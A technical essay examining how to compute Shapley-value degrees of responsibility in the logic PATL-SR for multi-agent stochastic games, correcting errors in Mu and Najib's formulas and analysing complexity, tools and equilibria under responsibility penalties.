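Here $\mathsf{bCR}_2$ is car 2's backward counterfactual responsibility, and $\vec\sigma$ is a given strategy profile. The formula means that car 2's degree of responsibility for a crash in the next step is at most 0.3 under that profile. If neither car brakes, the formula is true because car 2's degree is 0.24, but the same formula for car 1 would be false because its degree is 0.64.

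In the first two formulas, the angle brackets contain a coalition that is looking for a strategy, but in the third they contain the agents among whom the Shapley value divides responsibility. If the brackets in the third formula contained only car 1, its degree would be 0.48, the amount it adds when it joins first. A $\mathbf{D}$ formula therefore cannot express the true claim that car 1 has a strategy that keeps its own degree at 0 whatever car 2 does.

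Anyone who implements PATL-SR should use Mu and Najib's original definition of the degree of responsibility, because their restatement for the logic omits a factorial from the weights and subtracts $v(\{i\})$ where it should subtract $v(J)$. With two agents, these errors make every degree 0.

### The algorithm

To calculate agent $i$'s degree of responsibility under a given strategy profile:

1. List every coalition $J$ that does not contain agent $i$.
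2. Fix the strategies of the agents in $J$. This leaves a Markov decision process for everyone else. Solve it for the lowest probability of the outcome, $v(J)$.
3. Fix agent $i$'s strategy as well, and solve again to get $v(J \cup \{i\})$.
4. Multiply the difference by the Shapley weight for a coalition of that size, and add the result to a running total.

For car 1 there are two coalitions to consider, the empty one and {car 2}. If neither car brakes, they give the familiar differences of 0.48 and 0.80, and the total is 0.64. (Mu and Najib's printed algorithm also lacks the factorial. It gives the second difference no weight and returns 0.24.)

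When the outcome can take several steps, the second and third steps of the algorithm require more work. Suppose the outcome is reaching a bad state within $k$ steps, and let $p_t(s)$ be the lowest probability of this from state $s$ with $t$ steps left. It is 1 if $s$ is bad. Otherwise $p_0(s) = 0$ and

$$p_t(s) = \min_{b} \sum_{s'} P_J(s' \mid s, b)\, p_{t-1}(s').$$

Here $b$ is a joint action of the agents outside $J$, and $P_J$ gives the probability of each next state when the agents in $J$ follow their fixed strategies. The calculation, called value iteration, starts with one step left and works up to $k$. Then $v(J)$ is the value of $p_k$ in the initial state.

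### What polynomial space means for running time

Each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions, but Mu and Najib prove that the calculation is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The algorithm needs little memory because it handles one coalition at a time. It stores the members of the current coalition, the values for the current Markov decision process and the running total, and can then overwrite everything except the total.

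The time needed grows quickly with the number of agents. With 40 agents, there are about 550 billion coalitions that do not contain a given agent, and a computer that handled a million of them per second would take about six days. With 60 agents, it would take about 18,000 years, although it would need only slightly more memory.

In practice, a program might save time by using more memory to store coalition values. Running the algorithm separately for each of 20 agents means solving about 21 million decision processes, but there are only about a million different coalition values, which take around 8 megabytes to store.

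PSPACE is only an upper bound, so the calculation is not necessarily slow. If all $n$ agents choose between two actions in the same state, the table of transition probabilities has $2^n$ rows for that state. There are no more coalitions than rows, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

Games are difficult when many agents act in different states, because the table is short but there are still $2^n$ coalitions. Suppose a different agent controls each junction of a delivery network, and every agent's strategy is to send the parcel to a dead end. A group could have saved the parcel only if its members controlled every junction on some safe route. Calculating a degree of responsibility involves counting these groups, and nobody knows a fast way to do this in general. Baier and colleagues prove a comparable result for pessimistic responsibility in transition systems, where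 calculating an exact share is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Mu and Najib also prove that model checking for full PATL-SR is in PSPACE. They conclude that this is no harder than model checking for rPATL, an earlier logic with bounds on probability and reward but not on responsibility. This means only that both logics have the same known upper bound on memory. A responsibility formula can still take much longer to check than a probability formula, because it requires a calculation for every coalition.

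The running time also depends on the time limit $k$. Value iteration needs $k$ rounds, so a limit of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but a million rounds to process. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) studies how hard it is to decide whether a given first action is part of an optimal plan for collecting reward over a fixed number of steps. This problem is EXPTIME-complete if the number of steps is written in binary, so the worst cases need exponential time. Mu and Najib claim that each coalition value takes only polynomial time. This is true of value iteration if time is measured against $k$ itself, but not if it is measured against the number of digits in $k$.

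### Strategies that depend on the time left

A more serious problem with using value iteration is that Mu and Najib's definition allows only memoryless strategies. Value iteration chooses a new best action for each number of steps left, so it can find a lower probability than any memoryless strategy achieves.

Suppose a machine starts to make a noise with either one or two minutes left in a shift, each equally likely. The operator can shut it down, which damages it with probability 0.15 and otherwise ends the danger. Or she can let it run for another minute, which damages it with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves her in the same state. The outcome is damage before the shift ends.

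| Strategy | Two minutes left | One minute left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shut down | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always let it run | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Shut down with two minutes left, let it run with one | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Only the first two strategies are memoryless. Mixing them does not help, because letting the machine run with probability $q$ gives an average of $0.15 + 0.0175q - 0.0225q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. The lowest probability under the definition is therefore 0.145, but value iteration returns 0.125.

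This changes the degrees of responsibility. If the operator always lets the machine run, her degree is 0 under the definition, but the algorithm gives her 0.02 for failing to use a strategy that the definition does not allow. If she always shuts it down, her degree should be 0.005, but the algorithm returns 0.025.

Mu and Najib leave strategies with memory to future work, but their algorithm already assumes them. The memory required can be substantial. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) shows that strategies that use a counter to come close to the best probability of reaching a target within a time limit need more memory as the number of states in the model grows.

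One way to remove the mismatch is to keep the definition and search only among memoryless strategies. The search would have to include mixed strategies, because in some games with a deadline a mixed memoryless strategy does better than every pure one. It could also be slow. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves that finding the best pure memoryless strategy is NP-hard for a different goal, reaching a target at the lowest discounted cost. This does not settle the question for coalition values, but it shows that a simpler kind of strategy is not necessarily easier to find. Mu and Najib's proof would also need to replace the step that solves each decision process in polynomial time.

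A better solution is to include the time remaining in the state. The machine's noisy state becomes two states, "noisy with two minutes left" and "noisy with one minute left", and a memoryless strategy can now choose a different action in each. Value iteration then gives the correct answer, but there can be up to $k$ times as many states. This solution is appropriate only if the agents know how much time is left. An operator who doesn't know when her shift ends could not have achieved 0.125, so she should not be held responsible for falling short of it.

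Mu and Najib's current approach treats the probability of every action in every state as an unknown. They expect that agents with memory would require a different approach. This may be true of memory in general, but the current approach could handle a clock, which only adds more states and therefore more unknowns.

### Software for concurrent stochastic games

Mu and Najib's May 2026 paper reports no implementation or benchmark, so their method has no measured running time. Existing programs can do parts of the calculation.

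The main program for concurrent stochastic games is PRISM-games, an extension of the free model checker PRISM. It has supported these games since version 3.0 in 2020. PRISM's website lists PRISM-games 3.2.2 as released in January 2026 and 4.11 as the current version of PRISM itself.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested version 3.0 on models with up to 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions. Every model took less than two hours, and most took much less. One model, of two robots crossing a 24-by-24 grid, had about 330,000 states. The program took about four minutes to find the highest probability with which one robot could guarantee reaching its goal within 24 steps without a crash.

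Solving a small game in each state took most of the time in these tests. Computing a coalition value does not require this, because the coalition's strategies are fixed. The degrees of responsibility for two robots depend on only four coalition values, so computing them should be feasible on a model of this size. A user could build one model for each coalition, use PRISM to compute the lowest probability of the outcome in each, and combine the results with a short script. The results would assume agents who can take the time left into account when they act.

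Probability formulas in PATL-SR need more care because PRISM-games treats a coalition as a single player, which can use one coin toss to choose every member's action. Mu and Najib's agents randomise separately, which can lower their chance of winning. Suppose two allies win if they choose the same side of a coin and an opponent fails to guess which side. With a shared coin toss they can guarantee a win probability of one half, but with separate tosses they can guarantee only a quarter. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies separate randomisation in concurrent games, with an implementation that builds on PRISM-games. This difference does not affect coalition values, because agents facing fixed strategies do not need to randomise.

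Another recent extension deals with uncertain probabilities. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend PRISM-games to models in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. This would be useful at the junction, where the braking figures could only be estimates. If car $i$ fails to stop with probability $f_i$ when it brakes, and neither car brakes, then

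$$D_1 = \tfrac12(1 - f_1)(1 + f_2), \qquad D_2 = \tfrac12(1 + f_1)(1 - f_2).$$

Suppose $f_1 = 0.2$ but $f_2$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Car 1's degree then lies between 0.60 and 0.68, and car 2's between 0.18 and 0.30. Calculating a separate interval for each coalition value and then combining them would widen car 1's range to 0.58–0.70, because $f_2$ could then be 0.7 in one coalition value and 0.5 in another. A robust version of the degree would have to vary the uncertain probabilities in all the coalition values together.

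### Sampling coalitions

When there are too many coalitions to list, a program can estimate the Shapley value by random sampling. For each draw, it picks a coalition size from 0 to $n-1$, each equally likely, then picks a random coalition of that size that excludes agent $i$ and records how much agent $i$ would add. The average over many draws is an unbiased estimate of the agent's degree of responsibility, because the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight.

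Since each recorded difference lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of an estimate from $M$ independent draws is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_i(1 - D_i)}{M}}.$$

With 2,500 draws, the standard error is at most 0.01, however many agents there are. Estimating the degree of one agent among 60 then requires solving 5,000 decision processes, compared with more than $10^{18}$ for the exact answer. Small degrees are harder to estimate precisely relative to their size. If the 60 agents share a total of 1 equally, each has a degree of about 0.017, and the standard error could be as much as 15 per cent of that.

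Baier and colleagues included a similar method in their 2024 tool for transition systems, where the states are the players who share responsibility. Their sampler draws the same number of coalitions of each size. They ran it 20 times on each model, using a laptop, and measured how far the estimates deviated from a reference value.

| Model | States | Draws in 1 second | Standard deviation | Draws in 60 seconds | Standard deviation |
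|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden railway station | 54 | 1,286,800 | 0.0009 | 76,475,900 | 0.0001 |
| File transfer | 886 | 71,200 | 0.0087 | 3,826,800 | 0.0011 |
| Anonymous message routing | 1,198 | 49,300 | 0.0120 | 2,177,800 | 0.0018 |
| Eight generals agreeing on an attack | 1,280 | 7,900 | 0.0909 | 313,600 | 0.0104 |

The one-second result for the generals is unreliable because the sample covered too few coalitions. For the larger models, Baier and colleagues could not calculate the exact shares, so they used the average of the 60-second runs as the reference value. An error common to all those runs would not show up in the table. An error of 0.01 is also more serious when 1,280 states share a total of 1 than when a few agents do.

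In the Dresden station analysis, a train had arrived at the wrong platform. One switch alone could have corrected the route, and it received 3/4 of the responsibility. Three other switches could have corrected it only together, and each received 1/12.

### Grouping and refinement

Baier and colleagues' tool can also treat several states as one player. For a file-transfer model with 5,192 states, 60 seconds of sampling was not enough, but after they grouped the states into 64 players, one second of sampling gave a standard deviation of 0.0006.

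However, grouping players can change their shares of responsibility as well as the running time. In one of their railway examples, five similar switches have a combined share of about 0.12 when each is a separate player, but 0.17 when they form a group. The share of another switch, which needs the help of any one of the five to avoid an accident, falls from 0.36 to 0.17. A modeller faces the same choice in Mu and Najib's games, where a company's five lorries could be treated as one agent or as five. The choice should depend on who makes the decisions, even if one version is quicker to calculate.

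In the extended version of their 2025 paper, Baier and colleagues automate part of the grouping. Their new tool can start with all the states in one block. It finds and splits the blocks that make a difference to some coalition, repeating this until every such block contains a single player. The remaining players have no responsibility, so the tool can ignore them when it calculates the shares.

This refinement method works well when few players matter. One model of a medical laboratory had 1.7 million states, which the researchers grouped into 53 players. That is too many for listing every coalition, which is feasible only up to about 30 players. With refinement, the tool took less than 30 seconds and assigned the scheduler and one centrifuge a share of 1/2 each. The centrifuge's code turned out to contain a wrong comparison sign, which could make it stop too early. But refinement does not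 help when every player matters. In a model of three philosophers competing for forks, where all 22 players had some responsibility, it increased the running time from 0.73 to about 0.9 seconds.

The tool does not accept models with probabilities, so it cannot analyse the junction. But the reasoning behind refinement would also apply to Mu and Najib's degrees, because it requires only that a coalition's value never falls when another agent joins. Refinement would be most useful in a large system where most agents have no influence on the outcome. At the junction, it would not reduce the computation when neither car brakes, since both cars then have positive degrees.

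## Nash equilibria when agents weigh responsibility against reward

An observer calculates degrees of responsibility from strategies that the agents have already chosen. Agents who expect this assessment may choose differently. Mu and Najib model them by giving each agent a utility with two parts, its expected reward and a penalty for its responsibility:

$$u_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma[\text{reward of } i] - \lambda\, D_i(\sigma).$$

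The responsibility weight $\lambda$ is the most reward an agent will give up for each unit by which it lowers its degree of responsibility. With $\lambda = 10$, an agent will give up as much as 0.5 of reward to lower its degree by 0.05. Every agent has the same $\lambda$. Its value depends on the unit of reward, so if rewards change from euros to cents, $\lambda$ must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

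(Mu and Najib's formula for the reward part is correct only for a single step. It weights each reward by the probability of that step's transition alone, so in a longer game it counts an early reward once for every way in which play could continue.)

### Action probabilities as unknowns

To search for equilibria, Mu and Najib replace the probabilities in a strategy with variables, one for each action available to each agent in each state. The variables lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's variables for one state add up to 1. At the junction this leaves two unknowns, the braking probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$. Transition probabilities become polynomials in these unknowns. For example, the probability that car 1 brakes, car 2 carries on and they crash is $0.2x_1(1 - x_2)$.

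Each variable belongs to a single agent. If joint actions had their own variables, the model would allow behaviour such as "half the time both cars brake, and half the time neither does", which two drivers who randomise separately cannot produce.

The search first keeps the strategy profiles that satisfy a given formula, then looks for Nash equilibria among them. Suppose the formula requires a crash probability of at most 0.16. A profile satisfies this if $(1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2) \le 0.16$. If car 1 always brakes, car 2 must brake at least half the time.

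Mu and Najib use the same formula for this requirement and for the outcome that the agents are responsible for. Taken literally, this means an analyst who penalises crashes would have to look for equilibria in which the cars crash, so the requirement needs a separate formula.

An equilibrium must also withstand deviations to profiles that fail the filter. Suppose car 1 always brakes and car 2 would rather never brake. Among the profiles that pass the filter, car 2 does best by braking exactly half the time. This looks stable only if we ignore deviations that fail the filter. Car 2 is free to make them, so it will stop braking.

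For the second step, Mu and Najib use the fact that an agent in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes. Each pair of those actions gives one equation, and the solutions are the candidate equilibria.

### The published answer

In Mu and Najib's example, braking pays car 1 3 and car 2 1, and not braking pays them 2 and 3. A crash costs car 1 3 and car 2 1. The outcome is a crash in the next step, and $\lambda$ is 10. They print these utilities:

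$$u_1 = x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 1.6x_1x_2 - 1, \qquad u_2 = -3.6x_1 - 2x_2 + 4.8x_1x_2 + 2.$$

Car 1 is indifferent between its actions when $1 - 1.6x_2 = 0$, so $x_2 = 0.625$. Car 2 is indifferent when $-2 + 4.8x_1 = 0$, so $x_1 \approx 0.42$. These values give the only equilibrium of the utilities as printed, and the cars would crash half the time if they played it.

The printed utilities do not follow from the definitions, however. The responsibility terms rest on these coalition values:

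$$v(\{1,2\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0.2x_1(1 - x_2), \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\varnothing) = 0.12x_1x_2.$$

The value of both cars together should be the total crash probability, but $0.2x_1(1-x_2)$ covers only the crashes in which car 1 brakes and car 2 does not. It is 0 when neither car brakes, even though a crash is then certain. The empty coalition's value should not contain $x_1$ or $x_2$, because the empty coalition fixes nobody's strategy. These mistakes cause the impossible negative degree mentioned earlier.

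The reward terms have a different fault, since they include only the cases that end in a crash. Car 2 gets $3 - 1 = 2$ if it carries on and crashes, and nothing if it carries on and passes safely, so it profits from crashing. For car 1, the same way of counting gives

$$-(1 - x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2) = x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.4x_1x_2 - 1,$$

but Mu and Najib print $-1.6$ where $-0.4$ should stand. Correcting the errors one after another, with $\lambda$ still at 10, changes the equilibrium twice.

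| Version | Car 1 brakes | Car 2 brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.42 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| With car 1's coefficient corrected | always | always | 0.12 |
| With the degrees of responsibility corrected too | always | always | 0.12 |
| With rewards for safe passage included too | always | never | 0.20 |

### The junction recalculated

To apply the definition properly, we count each car's action reward once and the cost of a crash once. The expected rewards are then

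$$\begin{aligned}
\text{car 1:}\quad & 2 + x_1 - 3(1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2),\\
\text{car 2:}\quad & 3 - 2x_2 - (1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Car 1 always brakes, whatever $\lambda$ is. Braking gives it 1 more reward than carrying on and makes a low-reward crash less likely, so its expected reward rises by at least 2.44. Braking also lowers its responsibility, so car 1 faces no trade-off in this example.

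Car 2 faces a trade-off between reward and responsibility. If car 1 brakes, car 2's expected reward is $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$ from carrying on and $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$ from braking. Braking therefore lowers its expected reward by 1.92 and its degree of responsibility from 0.08 to 0. Car 2 prefers to brake only if $0.08\lambda > 1.92$, or $\lambda > 24$. When it brakes, the crash probability falls from 0.2 to 0.12. At $\lambda = 24$, car 2 is indifferent, and any braking probability is part of an equilibrium.

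With $\lambda = 10$, the published profile is far from an equilibrium, because Car 1 could gain about 4.8 in utility by always braking.

Car 1's braking raises the $\lambda$ needed to make car 2 brake. If car 1 never braked, car 2's braking would prevent more crashes, so it would lower car 2's reward by only 1.6. It would also lower car 2's responsibility by 0.24, so any $\lambda$ above about 6.7 would be enough.

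### A penalty on the harm itself

A simpler way to discourage crashes is to penalize every agent in proportion to the crash probability, regardless of who is responsible. For each unit of penalty, car 2's incentive to brake is then how much braking lowers that probability, whereas under the responsibility penalty it is how much braking lowers its own degree of responsibility.

| | Penalty on the crash probability | Penalty on responsibility |
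|---|---|---|
| Car 1's incentive to brake | $0.80 - 0.32x_2$ | $0.64 - 0.16x_2$ |
| Car 2's incentive to brake | $0.40 - 0.32x_1$ | $0.24 - 0.16x_1$ |

Car 2's two incentives are equal only when car 1 always brakes. Otherwise the responsibility penalty is the weaker of the two, because the Shapley value assigns car 2 only half of the responsibility for crashes that either car could have prevented alone.

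At the junction, a penalty on the harm deters more than a responsibility penalty at the same nominal rate, but it also penalizes careful drivers. When car 1 brakes and car 2 does not, the harm penalty applies to both cars for the crash probability of 0.2, whereas car 1's responsibility penalty is zero.

The comparison can go the other way when the agents together do more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose storing its waste costs each of the three factories on the lake 1, and any one release kills all the fish. If all three release solvent, no factory can save the fish alone. A penalty on the harm, however large, gives no factory a reason to store its waste, so all three releasing remains an equilibrium. Under the responsibility penalty, a factory that releases solvent has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on how many others do the same, and storing its waste reduces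 this to 0. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3, storing is each factory's best choice whatever the others do.

Now suppose the fish die only if all three factories release solvent. Each factory could then save them by not releasing, so all three releasing is no longer an equilibrium once the harm penalty exceeds 1. With the responsibility penalty, $\lambda$ must still exceed 3, because each factory's degree of responsibility is only 1/3.

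In these examples, the harm penalty depends only on how much harm an agent adds when it joins last, with everyone else's behavior fixed. The responsibility penalty depends on the average harm the agent adds across all positions in the joining order, so it is stronger than the harm penalty when agents duplicate each other's harm and weaker when the harm requires all of them.

The two penalties also require different information. An authority can charge for harm by collecting a fixed sum after each crash, without knowing how either car chose its action. To charge for responsibility, it must know both cars' strategies, including the probability of each action. It might read these from a self-driving car's software, but it could not infer them from one accident.

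### A game without an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. His proof relies on each player's utility being linear in that player's own action probabilities. Expected reward in a one-step game is linear in this way, but the degree of responsibility need not be.

Mu and Najib try to prove that equilibria exist using a weaker property, quasi-concavity. A utility is quasi-concave if a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two. They claim that utilities are quasi-concave whenever the outcome is reaching some state (reachability) or avoiding it (safety). They argue that agents who want to bring about or prevent such an outcome can always do as well with a pure strategy as with a mixed one, and that coalition values must therefore be linear.

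This does not follow, because the best pure response of the agents outside a coalition can change as the coalition's strategy changes. In a one-step game, each possible response gives a crash probability that is linear in agent $i$'s action probabilities. The coalition value is the lowest of these probabilities, so its graph can bend where two lines cross. In the junction example, the graph does not bend because braking is always the best response.

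Consider two agents who each pick heads or tails. The harm is a match, which pays agent 1 2 and costs agent 2 2. Suppose agent 1 picks heads with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. If agent 1 keeps its strategy, agent 2 can avoid a match most often by picking whichever side agent 1 picks less often. So

$$v(\{1\}) = \min(p,\, 1 - p), \qquad v(\{2\}) = \min(q,\, 1 - q), \qquad v(\varnothing) = 0.$$

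Let $m$ be the actual probability of a match. Agent 1's degree of responsibility is

$$D_1 = \tfrac12 \min(p, 1-p) + \tfrac12\big(m - \min(q, 1-q)\big).$$

Agent 1 becomes more responsible by mixing, because agent 2 then has no sure way to avoid the match. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and agent 2 mixes evenly, so that a match has probability 1/2 whatever agent 1 does.

| Agent 1's probability of heads | Expected reward | Degree of responsibility | Utility |
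|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The even mixture is worse than both pure strategies it combines, so the utility is not quasi-concave, even though a match in the next step is a reachability outcome.

With $\lambda = 2$, the two utilities come to

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= m - \min(p, 1-p) + \min(q, 1-q),\\
u_2 &= -3m - \min(q, 1-q) + \min(p, 1-p).
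\end{aligned}$$

The game has no equilibrium. Each agent's best responses are all pure, whatever the other agent does, so any equilibrium would have to be pure. But agent 2 would switch if their choices match, and agent 1 would switch if they differ.

The result holds even when the penalty is small. With $\lambda = 0$ the game is ordinary matching pennies, and both agents mix evenly in equilibrium. Any $\lambda$ above 0 and below 4 removes that equilibrium without creating another. When $\lambda$ is 4 or more, agent 1 no longer gains by seeking a match, and the profiles in which the agents choose different actions become equilibria. A small $\lambda$ matters little in practice, though, because if both agents mix evenly, neither can gain more than $\lambda/4$ by deviating. With $\lambda = 0.04$, that gain is at most 0.01.

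Equilibria can also fail to exist when players have several objectives, such as a commuter who cares about speed and comfort. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) studies such games. For example, if the commuter's utility is speed times comfort and two equally likely journeys give (0, 2) and (2, 0), the average of the two utilities is 0, but the utility of the average journey, (1, 1), is 1. If players evaluate each outcome separately and then average, the game is an ordinary finite game and has an equilibrium, but it may have none if they evaluate the average outcome. The responsibility penalty resembles the second case, because the degree of responsibility is calculated from the probabilities in the whole strategy.

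Ropke and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists if every utility is continuous and quasi-concave. They construct a two-player game that has no equilibrium and in which both utilities are strictly convex, meaning that the utility of an average of two different payoff combinations is always less than the average of their utilities. The responsibility penalty pushes utilities towards convexity. In a one-step game, a coalition value is the minimum of several linear functions, so an agent's degree of responsibility is concave in its own strategy, and subtracting $\lambda D_i$ makes the utility convex. Some pure strategy is therefore always a best response.

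Time limits create a separate problem, even when $\lambda$ is 0. The operator of the noisy machine, who had to act without knowing how many minutes were left, faced a higher risk of damage under some mixtures than under either pure strategy, so if her reward were the absence of damage, it would not be quasi-concave. Adding the remaining time to the state solves this problem for expected rewards, but it does not remove the nonlinearity that responsibility introduces.

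### The equations and the PSPACE claim

In the heads-or-tails game, Mu and Najib's indifference equations give $p = q = 1/2$. At that point each agent gets equal utility from heads and tails, as the equations require, but less from the mixture. The equations compare the pure actions only with each other, not with the mixture.

Quasi-concavity would not have justified the equations either, because it allows a mixture to be better than every action it combines. Ropke and colleagues give the example of an athlete who wants a balance of cardio and strength. Always running and always lifting each give her a utility of 4, but alternating between them gives 6.25, so neither pure action is a best response. Only a linear utility ensures that a mixture of equally good actions is exactly as good as each of them.

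Solving the equations can also miss equilibria. If we require both cars at the junction to be indifferent when $\lambda$ is 10, car 1's equation gives $x_2 \approx 3.8$, which is not a probability. The equilibrium is pure. To find it, a program must consider every set of actions each agent might use and check that no unused action would do better.

A 2025 example by Mu and colleagues, which puts no weight on responsibility, has the same kind of problem. Two agents each decide whether to catch a ball or skip it. One of the two indifference equations contains only $x_2$ and gives $x_2$ as about 0.78. The other then requires $x_1$ to be about 1.31. Mu and colleagues report 0.78 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$, which do not solve the equations.

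Mu and Najib prove that an equilibrium satisfying a given formula can be computed in polynomial space. Mu and colleagues give the argument in the October 2024 preprint of the 2025 paper. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations, and a known algorithm uses only polynomial space to decide whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities, a problem called the existential theory of the reals.

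The theorem cannot be right as stated, because there may be no equilibrium to compute. A similar result can be proved for one-step games, where a program can decide in polynomial space whether an equilibrium exists. Since some pure strategy is always a best response, the program need only check that no agent gains by switching to a pure action. It can represent each coalition value by an extra unknown that is at most every candidate for the minimum and equal to at least one of them. There are exponentially many coalitions, but the table of transition probabilities in a one-step game is just as long, so the number of conditions is polynomial in the input size.

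Longer games are harder for two reasons. First, the number of coalitions is exponential even if the table is short, so the list of conditions can become too long. Second, with memoryless strategies, a mixed deviation may be better than every pure one. The program would then have to check all deviations, which the existential theory cannot express directly because it only covers claims that suitable numbers exist.

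### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

The clearest case in which an equilibrium is guaranteed is a one-step game like the junction, where each agent has an action that best prevents the harm whatever the others do. Every coalition value is then linear in each member's action probabilities, so Nash's theorem applies.

An equilibrium also exists in one-step games if $\lambda$ is negative, which rewards agents for responsibility. Such a reward might suit a welcome outcome, such as a rescue. The bends in the utility then make it concave, which satisfies the condition of Ropke and colleagues. But an agent may strictly prefer a mixture to any single action, so the indifference equations remain unreliable.

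Another guarantee comes from the Shapley value itself. Let $n$ be the number of agents, and define one number for the whole strategy profile:

$$\Phi(\sigma) = \sum_{J \neq \varnothing} \frac{(|J| - 1)!\,(n - |J|)!}{n!}\, v(J).$$

When agent $i$ changes its strategy, only the values of coalitions that contain it can change. The change in its degree of responsibility therefore equals the change in $\Phi$. At the junction, $\Phi$ is half the sum of the values of the three non-empty coalitions. If car 2 never brakes and car 1 stops braking, $\Phi$ rises from 0.26 to 0.90, and car 1's degree of responsibility also rises by 0.64.

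A function with this property is called a potential, and it makes equilibria easy to find. If each agent's expected reward depends only on its own strategy, as with the factories' storage costs, then the profile that maximises the sum of all the rewards minus $\lambda\Phi$ is an equilibrium. Any agent that could gain by deviating would also raise this total. The same method works if all agents receive the same reward, provided the total counts that reward only once. The method does not require linearity and covers games of any length. It fails in the heads-or-tails game because the agents' rewards depend on each other's choices and are directly opposed.

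The connection between the Shapley value and potential functions is well established in economics. Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, showed that each player's Shapley value is their marginal contribution to a single function defined on cooperative games. Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved that a game has a potential exactly when its payoffs are the Shapley values of a particular class of cooperative games, one for each strategy profile. In *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010), players choose which group to join and divide its profit by a rule based on the Shapley value. These games also have a potential, so they always have a pure-strategy equilibrium.

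If none of these conditions holds, one can change what the agents are allowed to do. *From Nash to Cournot-Nash equilibria via the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2014) states a standard theorem that a game with a continuous range of strategies has an equilibrium if costs are continuous and players may randomise over whole strategies. In the heads-or-tails game, each agent would toss a coin before play, adopt either "always heads" or "always tails", and bear responsibility for the strategy it adopted. If both coins are fair, this is an equilibrium.

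The chance of a match is 1/2 either way. Each agent's degree is 1/4 if its strategy contains the coin toss, and averages 1/4 if both agents toss beforehand. But the effect of deviating differs. If agent 2's strategy contains the toss, agent 1 can reduce its degree to 0 by playing a pure strategy. If agent 2 tosses beforehand, agent 1 cannot reduce its average degree below 1/4. A company that installs a robot with a built-in random choice would therefore face different incentives from a company that randomly picks which of two predictable robots to install, and it is not obvious that the incentives should differ.

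*Language-based Games* (2013), which studies preferences that depend on more than the players' strategies, also contains a game with no equilibrium. It suggests that the problem may be the notion of Nash equilibrium itself, which requires players to know one another's mixed strategies. This assumption is demanding for responsibility too, because an agent cannot calculate its own degree of responsibility without knowing the exact probabilities of the others' actions.

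### Who sets the responsibility weight

Mu and Najib treat $\lambda$ as given. Mu and colleagues (2025) suggest that different ways of weighing reward and responsibility can represent different norms imposed on the agents, with a sanction or reward attached to responsibility. On this view, $\lambda$ is a fine chosen by a regulator or system designer. It could also represent an agent's own concern about causing harm, and the weight would then probably differ between agents. At the junction, only car 2's weight matters, and an owner who cared only about car 2's reward would set that weight below 24.

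A regulator needs some basis for choosing $\lambda$. When car 2 starts to brake, it loses 1.92 in expected reward, while car 1 gains 0.24 because crashes become rarer. Together the cars lose 1.68 to reduce the crash probability by 0.08. Braking is therefore worthwhile only if a crash does more than $1.68 / 0.08 = 21$ of damage to other people, such as pedestrians. Adding the 3 that car 1 loses in a crash gives the threshold of 24. The right $\lambda$ for car 2 is therefore the total damage that a crash does to everyone except car 2.

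This rule works because car 1 always brakes, so car 2's degree of responsibility equals the crash probability it could have prevented. When the responsibility penalty is weaker than a penalty on the harm, setting $\lambda$ equal to the damage would deter too little. For the three factories that kill the fish only by acting together, $\lambda$ would have to be three times the damage.

If no equilibrium satisfies the required formula, Mu and colleagues suggest repairing the system with explicit norms or different rewards. Raising $\lambda$ is one such repair. For example, if the crash probability must be at most 0.16, no equilibrium qualifies at $\lambda = 10$, but the only equilibrium at $\lambda = 25$ does.

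### Choosing among several equilibria

Penalizing responsibility can remove bad equilibria but still leave agents with more than one good equilibrium to choose from. For example, two cars that meet head-on in a lane crash if they choose the same side. Without a responsibility penalty, this game has three equilibria. The cars choose different sides in two of them, and in the third each car picks a side with equal probability, so they crash half the time. Any positive $\lambda$ eliminates the third equilibrium, because each car can lower its degree of responsibility by being predictable. The other two remain, with no crashes and no responsibility for either car, but the cars still need a convention to choose between them.

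When the fish die only if all three factories release solvent, a $\lambda$ above 3 leaves three pure equilibria. In each, one factory pays to store its waste and the other two release solvent. The fish survive, so no factory bears any responsibility. The three equilibria have the same total cost and differ only in which factory pays it.

Where equilibria differ in total utility, one can choose the social welfare equilibrium of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which has the largest sum. Efficiency gives this sum a simple form. The degrees add up to the attributable value, so with the same $\lambda$ for every agent,

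$$\sum_i u_i = \text{total expected reward} - \lambda\,\big(P(\varphi) - v(\varnothing)\big).$$

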